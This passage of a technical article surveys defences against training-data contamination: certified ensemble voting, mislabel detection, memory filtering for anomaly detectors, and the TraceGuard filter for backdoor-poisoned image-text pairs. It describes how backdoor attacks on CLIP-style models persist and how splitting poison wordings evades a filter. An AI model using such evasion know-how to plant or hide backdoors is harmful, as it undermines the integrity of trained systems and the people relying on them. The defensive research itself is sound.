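Using more parts allows larger certificates, since a vote among k models can never be certified against more than k/2 changes, but it leaves each model with less training data. In Levine and Feizi's original version, with CIFAR-10 divided into 50 parts, single models averaged 56.4% accuracy and their vote reached 70.2%. With 250 parts, the figures were 35.2% and 55.7%. An ordinary ResNet-34 trained on the whole set reaches about 93%. On MNIST, where a model can learn a good deal from a few dozen images, 1,200 parts still gave a clean accuracy of 95.9%.

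The run-off itself lowers clean accuracy only slightly. But training many models can take a lot of computation, and some certified defences use more than 1,000 models (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025, *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*).

Voting can tolerate more poisoned examples when the models need less training data, as the conjecture predicts. Wang and colleagues trained the voting models with better data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images. At similar certified accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB.

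The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learnt from the full set of unlabelled images, so each needs few labels. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 label flips, compared with nine added or removed images in their best general result. A version specialised for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart kept a certified accuracy of 95.5% with up to 5,952 of 13,007 labels flipped, which is nearly 46% and close to the median's breakdown point. The two digits probably form such distinct groups that labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

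### Why certificates are smaller than known attacks

Published attacks on CIFAR-10 use far more poison than these certificates cover. Xu and colleagues altered as few as 50 images, which changed the answer for consistently classified dogs in 26% of attempts. Altering 50 images counts as 100 changes, but the certified accuracy in the table already falls to 27.5% at 20 changes. A certificate from 250 models can cover at most 125 changes. The strongest attack on overall accuracy described earlier corrupted 1,250 images and still left the network with 78% accuracy.

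Those attacks targeted single networks trained on the whole set, so they don't show how much poison it would take to defeat a vote. The certificate also covers the worst case, in which each poisoned example falls into a different part, reaches a model that votes for the right answer, and switches that vote to the strongest rival. Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for each test image, while a real attack on overall accuracy has to use one set for all of them. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe in practice.

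For attacks that only flip labels, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop one of these assumptions, that a single flip changes a model's vote. They calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips across the models that would change the ensemble's result. They do this for infinitely wide neural networks, which are equivalent to kernel methods and much easier to analyse.

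Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 label flips with CIFAR-10 divided into ten parts, where the standard calculation can never certify more than five. Dividing the data into 1,000 parts lowered the median to 173. For some test images, a single model of a related kind, trained on all the data, had certificates for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. In their tests, single models trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than votes among models of the same kind, so they ask whether splitting the data makes a model more or less robust.

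Their medians are below Levine and Feizi's 392, even though they include only correctly classified images. The two studies used different models, so the comparison between ten and 1,000 parts is more informative than the totals. The calculation is only approximate for networks of ordinary width.

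## Can contamination be found and its effects reduced?

Certified voting guarantees protection against only a few bad examples and lowers clean accuracy, so engineers mostly rely on defences without a guarantee. They can remove suspect examples before training, train with methods that limit the influence of each example, or correct a contaminated model's scores without changing the model.

| Approach | What the operator must supply | What can go wrong |
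|---|---|---|
| Removing suspect examples | the training data and a cut-off | the filter discards unusual but correct examples |
| Limiting influence | control over training and a suitable limit | the model learns too little from rare examples |
| Correcting scores | separate evidence about each new input | weak evidence spoils good scores |

A filter ranks examples by how suspicious they look, and the best cut-off depends on the contamination rate, which is usually unknown. Sukanya Patra and Souhaib Ben Taieb make this criticism of earlier filters in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*. The same criticism applies to latent outlier exposure, a training method that repeatedly guesses which examples are anomalies and uses an assumed contamination rate to constrain those guesses.

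Medians, symmetric losses, early stopping and voting all limit the influence of bad examples without identifying them. Someone still has to choose how much to limit that influence, and a small trusted validation set makes the choice much easier.

### Finding wrong labels

Most methods for finding wrong labels train a base model and use it to give every label a trust score. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* reports that these scores work better when the base model is calibrated so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

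Rao, Jiang and Xu (2025), in *SG-OIF*, base the score on influence instead. They keep a small set of reference examples, called anchors, and estimate how each training example affects the loss on them. As before, g is the slope of the loss on one example and H is the curvature. For training example i and anchor v,

score = −c_v φ_vᵀg_i, where φ_v ≈ H⁻¹g_v

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would raise the loss on the anchor, which tends to happen when the example's label is wrong. Computing H⁻¹g_v exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the method improves its estimate φ_v a little at each training step. The remaining error is r = g_v − Hφ_v. The anchor's weight c_v is 1 − ‖r‖/τ, or zero if that is negative, where τ is a tolerance that changes during training. With τ = 0.2, an error of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.75, and any error above 0.2 removes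 the anchor from the calculation.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, about 91% of the 1% of examples ranked most suspicious were mislabelled. In a training set of 50,000 images, that is about 455 of 500 examples, but fewer than one in twenty of the 10,000 wrong labels. It is unclear how much computation the method needs, because one of the paper's tables puts it at 0.98 times the baseline on CIFAR-100 and another at 1.26 times. If the anchors contain the annotators' systematic mistakes, a training example with the same mistake will lower the loss on the anchors and look helpful.

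Confident learning, a widely used method for finding wrong labels, compares each label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that example. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that it often ranked labels by how likely they were to be wrong about as well as the paper's own method did, but caught only 42.3% of the wrong labels in a collection of chest X-rays because its cut-off was strict. In one demonstration, fine-tuning a model on data cleaned with the paper's method reduced test error by 33.8%.

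### Two different AUROCs

Papers on data cleaning often report an AUROC for detecting bad examples, which is the probability that the detection method ranks a randomly chosen bad training example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The final classifier's AUROC is measured on test inputs, and it can stay the same or fall after cleaning even when the detection AUROC is high.

Li and colleagues, whose ViT-S networks memorised nearly all their wrong labels, tested how well their label-swap score detects bad examples. Among scores that use only the final model, it had the highest detection AUROC in all 22 settings. It did about as well as TracIn, which also requires saved copies of the model from earlier in training. They measured the benefit of cleaning separately, by removing suspect examples, retraining the network and testing it again.

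A filter that detects bad training examples with an AUROC of 0.95 can still leave half of them in the data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples are bad, and the suspicion scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that removes 1% of the good examples then removes only half of the bad ones, and the contamination rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. How much this helps depends heavily on the model trained afterwards. For the five-neighbour detector with ten kinds of anomaly in the section on one-class detectors, it would reduce the share of kinds missed from 98% to about 57%. A classifier that follows the quadratic law would lose only a quarter as much as it did before filtering.

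In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), removing suspected mislabeled apps from the training data never raised the classifier's AUROC above its baseline of 0.7927. Removing the 7,598 apps (out of 870,514) that three detectors agreed were suspect lowered it by 0.0003, and flipping the suspect labels made no real difference. The paper points out that the suspects were under 1% of the data and that removing apps also removes useful information. The test labels came from the same collection process and contained the same errors, so the experiment can't show whether cleaning brought the classifier closer to the truth.

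*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) judges detectors by the share of wrong labels they miss, since a wrong label has to be flagged before anyone can correct it. This measure assumes that flagged labels are then corrected properly, but the paper acknowledges that relabelling can fail or introduce new errors.

### Cleaning a compressed memory

The August 2026 study by Chae and colleagues traced bad examples from the training set into the finished detector. These detectors compare new images with a memory of stored patches, which holds only 1% of the candidate patches. A common selection method repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen, so that the memory covers as much variety as possible.

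The farthest-patch rule favours defects because a rare patch far from the others adds a lot of coverage, whether it shows a scratch or a harmless variation, while another ordinary patch adds almost none. In one run, defective patches made up 0.42% of about three million candidates but 6.9% of the memory, 16 times their original share. Averaged over three selections of injected images, this factor ranged from 16 to 41 across two image collections (MVTec and VisA) and two pretrained networks (WRN50 and DINOv2). Random selection kept defects at about their original share. Applying the rule within each image separately reduced the factor to about 3, so most of the effect comes from choosing patches across all images at once.

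Chae and colleagues then added a filter called CleanCon. It draws 20 random groups, each with a fifth of the training images, and compares each image only with the groups that exclude it. It reconstructs each patch's features from the five most similar patches in a group and records the error. An image's score is the average error of its worst 0.5% of patches, which is about four patches. The filter keeps the half of the images with the lowest scores, and the original rule then fills a memory of the same size. The operator doesn't have to supply a contamination rate or a trusted dataset. However, a defect that recurs in many images would probably pass the filter, because similar patches in the other images would keep its error low.

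The table shows average precision for locating defective pixels, in points out of 100, with the contaminated share of the memory in brackets. In every row, 5% of the training images were defective.

| Images and network | No filter | Keep 50% of images | Keep 80% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec, WRN50 | 57.7 (6.5%) | 61.1 (0%) | 62.1 (0.009%) |
| MVTec, DINOv2 | 69.3 (9.5%) | 72.6 (0%) | 73.1 (0.010%) |
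| VisA, WRN50 | 39.3 (3.7%) | 39.7 (0.003%) | 40.6 (0.046%) |
| VisA, DINOv2 | 47.3 (4.7%) | 51.6 (0.002%) | 53.9 (0.027%) |

Averaged over many products, the filter raised average precision by 0.4 to 4.3 points in all 12 comparisons, which varied in collection, network and selection of injected images. For individual products, it raised precision in only 89 of 162 comparisons, so large gains on some products outweighed losses on others.

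Keeping 80% of the images beat keeping 50% in all 12 comparisons, although the memory was more contaminated at 80% in 11 of them and had no contamination at either setting in the twelfth. The AUROC for whole images also rose on average, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On VisA, keeping 90% was worse than keeping 80%.

### Why the purest memory is not the best

A filter that rejects unusual images also rejects unusual normal ones. Suppose some flawless bottles have a bright reflection, and the filter removes every picture of them. The memory may then contain no defects, but the detector will raise a false alarm whenever such a reflection appears. If the memory instead contains the reflections and one scratched patch, the detector may miss only scratches that closely resemble that patch.

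Chae and colleagues found this kind of loss when they filtered clean training images of six products. Keeping only half of the images lowered average precision by 0.94 points. In a separate test, they drew patches from more images, raising the share of normal images represented in the memory by about 21 percentage points, but average precision fell by 0.14 points. It seems to matter which normal patches the memory contains and where they lie in relation to the others.

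Contamination can still do harm. But even when the filter kept 80% of the images, it cut the contaminated share to about an eightieth or less of its unfiltered level. With so little contamination left, removing the rest can do more harm, through the loss of normal variety, than good.

Chae and colleagues also tested a method modelled on SoftPatch, which removes some suspicious patches and weights the rest by how reliable they appear. CleanCon had higher average precision in five of six settings. Each method had the higher whole-image AUROC in three settings, with the weighting method higher in every setting where the detector used WRN50. In the one setting where the weighting method had higher average precision, its memory was also more contaminated than CleanCon's (0.108% against 0.006%). Each setting had only one run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

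### Filtering planted examples

An attacker can make each poisoned example look ordinary, which defeats a filter that judges examples one at a time. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) instead filters image-text pairs by looking for patterns across them. A small set of poisoned pairs has to push the model in the same direction to have any effect, and this often leaves traces, such as one phrase attached to images that otherwise have little in common.

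TraceGuard uses a pretrained model to find each pair's nearest neighbours by image and by text. Six measurements then capture how well the two sets of neighbours agree, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit the image's neighbours better. The filter combines them into five rankings and counts how many of these place a pair in their top tenth. For a candidate set that makes up a share p of the data, let c be the average count inside the set minus the average outside. The filter starts with the set that maximises

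p(c − 2)

If c is 4 for the top 5% of pairs and 2.8 for the top 20%, the values are 0.10 and 0.16, so it selects the larger set. It then refines the selection by looking for rare phrases that many of the suspect pairs share, or for a sudden drop in one of the measurements. The operator doesn't supply the contamination rate or a description of the attack.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. After retraining, the measure of attack success was at most 1% for 13 of them. Which pairs were removed mattered more than how many. For the BadCLIP++ attack, the success rate was 88.7% without a filter, 4.2% after TraceGuard, and 88.8% after removing the same number of pairs at random.

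Detecting most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, the success rate was 79% after removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, and 1.6% after removing all the poison. The few examples that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack, as one would expect if the number of bad examples matters more than their share.

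The filter can also miss small poison sets entirely. In tests of BadCLIP++ at different contamination rates, it found none of the poison at any of the four rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. The low rate can't be the only reason, because the filter found every poisoned pair in the original BadCLIP++ test, where the removal figures imply a rate of about 0.3%. Its results also depend on the rest of the data and on the pretrained model used for the measurements. Replacing that model with a closely related one reduced recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%.

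Even when the data contained no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from single-source collections and 20% from a mixture of sources. An attacker who knows how the filter works can exploit its reliance on repetition. For one attack, splitting the poison between two wordings cut the filter's recall from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Clean data added later can also strengthen a backdoor, which limits what auditing a dataset separately can show.

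Defences that instead change training sometimes succeed where the filter fails, but they can reduce performance on clean data far more. RoCLIP, which revises the pairing of images and text during training, reduced the success of the ToxicTextCLIP attack by 93 points and clean performance by 18. A method based on regularisation reduced the success of another attack, VL-Trojan, by 96.6 points, but it also reduced clean performance by 92.4. TraceGuard reduced VL-Trojan's success by nearly the same amount, and clean performance fell by 1.2 points.

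### Correcting the scores afterwards

An operator who buys a finished detector may have no access to its training data. EPHAD, which Patra and Ben Taieb published in October 2025, is designed for this situation. Let s(x) be the detector's score for input x and T(x) a score from another source, both higher for inputs that look more normal. The corrected score is

s(x) + T(x)/β

A smaller β gives more weight to the new evidence, and the default is 0.5. Suppose a contaminated detector gives a defective product a normality score of 0.9 and a flawless one 0.8, while the new evidence gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With the default β, the corrected scores are 1.5 and 2.2, so the flawless product ranks as more normal. With β = 10, they are 0.93 and 0.87, so the defective product still ranks as more normal.

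The rule comes from multiplying the detector's estimate of how common an input is by exp(T(x)/β), then taking logarithms. If anomalies make up 10% of the contaminated distribution, and the evidence T(x) is perfect, equal to 1 for every normal input and 0 for every anomaly, the default β reduces their share to 0.1/(0.9e² + 0.1), or about 1.5%. Evidence that varies at random between inputs moves the estimate further from the truth.

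For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a pretrained model that compares each picture with descriptions such as "flawless" and "damaged". The table shows selected AUROCs with 10% contamination. MPDD is a collection of photographs of metal parts.

| Detector and images | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| PatchCore, MVTec | 0.705 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
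| PatchCore, VisA | 0.272 | 0.745 | 0.629 |
| FastFlow, VisA | 0.778 | 0.745 | 0.803 |
| Reverse Distillation, VisA | 0.863 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| ULSAD, MPDD | 0.777 | 0.600 | 0.728 |

The largest gains reflect CLIP's own performance more than the value of the correction. On CIFAR-10 and VisA, CLIP alone did better than PatchCore corrected with CLIP. FastFlow on VisA is better evidence for the correction, because the combination beat both FastFlow and CLIP alone. When the detector was much better than CLIP, as in the last two rows, the correction made results worse. Patra and Ben Taieb also tried choosing β automatically from the test scores. This reduced some of the losses, but Reverse Distillation on VisA still fell to 0.794.

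The injected defects also stayed in the test sets of MVTec, VisA and MPDD, so PatchCore could have stored patches from the same images it later had to flag. This probably helps explain its AUROC of 0.272. The gains would likely be smaller for new defects.

A simple method applied to the test inputs, such as the local outlier factor, can also provide evidence. On a tabular dataset of glass samples, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.775 and a contaminated neural network had 0.645. Combining the two gave 0.809.

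### A test to run on one's own data

Published results are a poor guide to a particular system because the damage depends so much on the data and the model. An engineer can measure the damage directly by deliberately contaminating the training data.

1. Set aside validation and test data with carefully checked labels, along with a separate pool of known bad examples. Keep every example from that pool, and its near-copies, out of the test set.
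2. Choose several contamination rates, such as 0, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. With 10,000 existing examples, a rate of 5% takes 526 bad ones.
3. Add the bad examples in at least two ways, once as a random mixture and once as many examples of a single kind. For label errors, compare random flips with a mistake that annotators actually make.
4. Retrain from scratch with the same settings and several seeds, drawing new bad examples for each seed.
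5. Plot the average and the spread of each measure against the contamination rate.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between runs. If their standard deviation is σ, a difference d between two averages is twice its standard error when each average covers about 8σ²/d² runs. In the water-treatment study, the local outlier factor had a standard deviation of 0.021, so detecting a fall of 0.02 would take about nine seeds at each rate.

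The plot should include AUROC, the false-negative and false-positive rates at the threshold or threshold rule the operator uses, and a robustness measure. The robustness measure should match the expected danger. It can be the error rate on slightly altered inputs, the AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or the success rate of a planted trigger.

If the error rates change but AUROC does not, the engineer should first try resetting the threshold on clean validation data. If only the robustness measure gets worse, the model may be memorising wrong labels or learning a trigger.

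The data at the starting point of the plot may already be contaminated. If 2% of the original data were bad, adding enough bad data to make up 5% of the final set brings the total to 6.9%. The experiment then measures the effect of the added contamination and can miss damage from the original 2%.

To judge a defence, the engineer can repeat the whole test with it switched on and compare the curves with and without it. The difference at zero added contamination shows how much the defence lowers performance when there is little to remove. The defence becomes worth using at the level of added contamination where the two curves cross.
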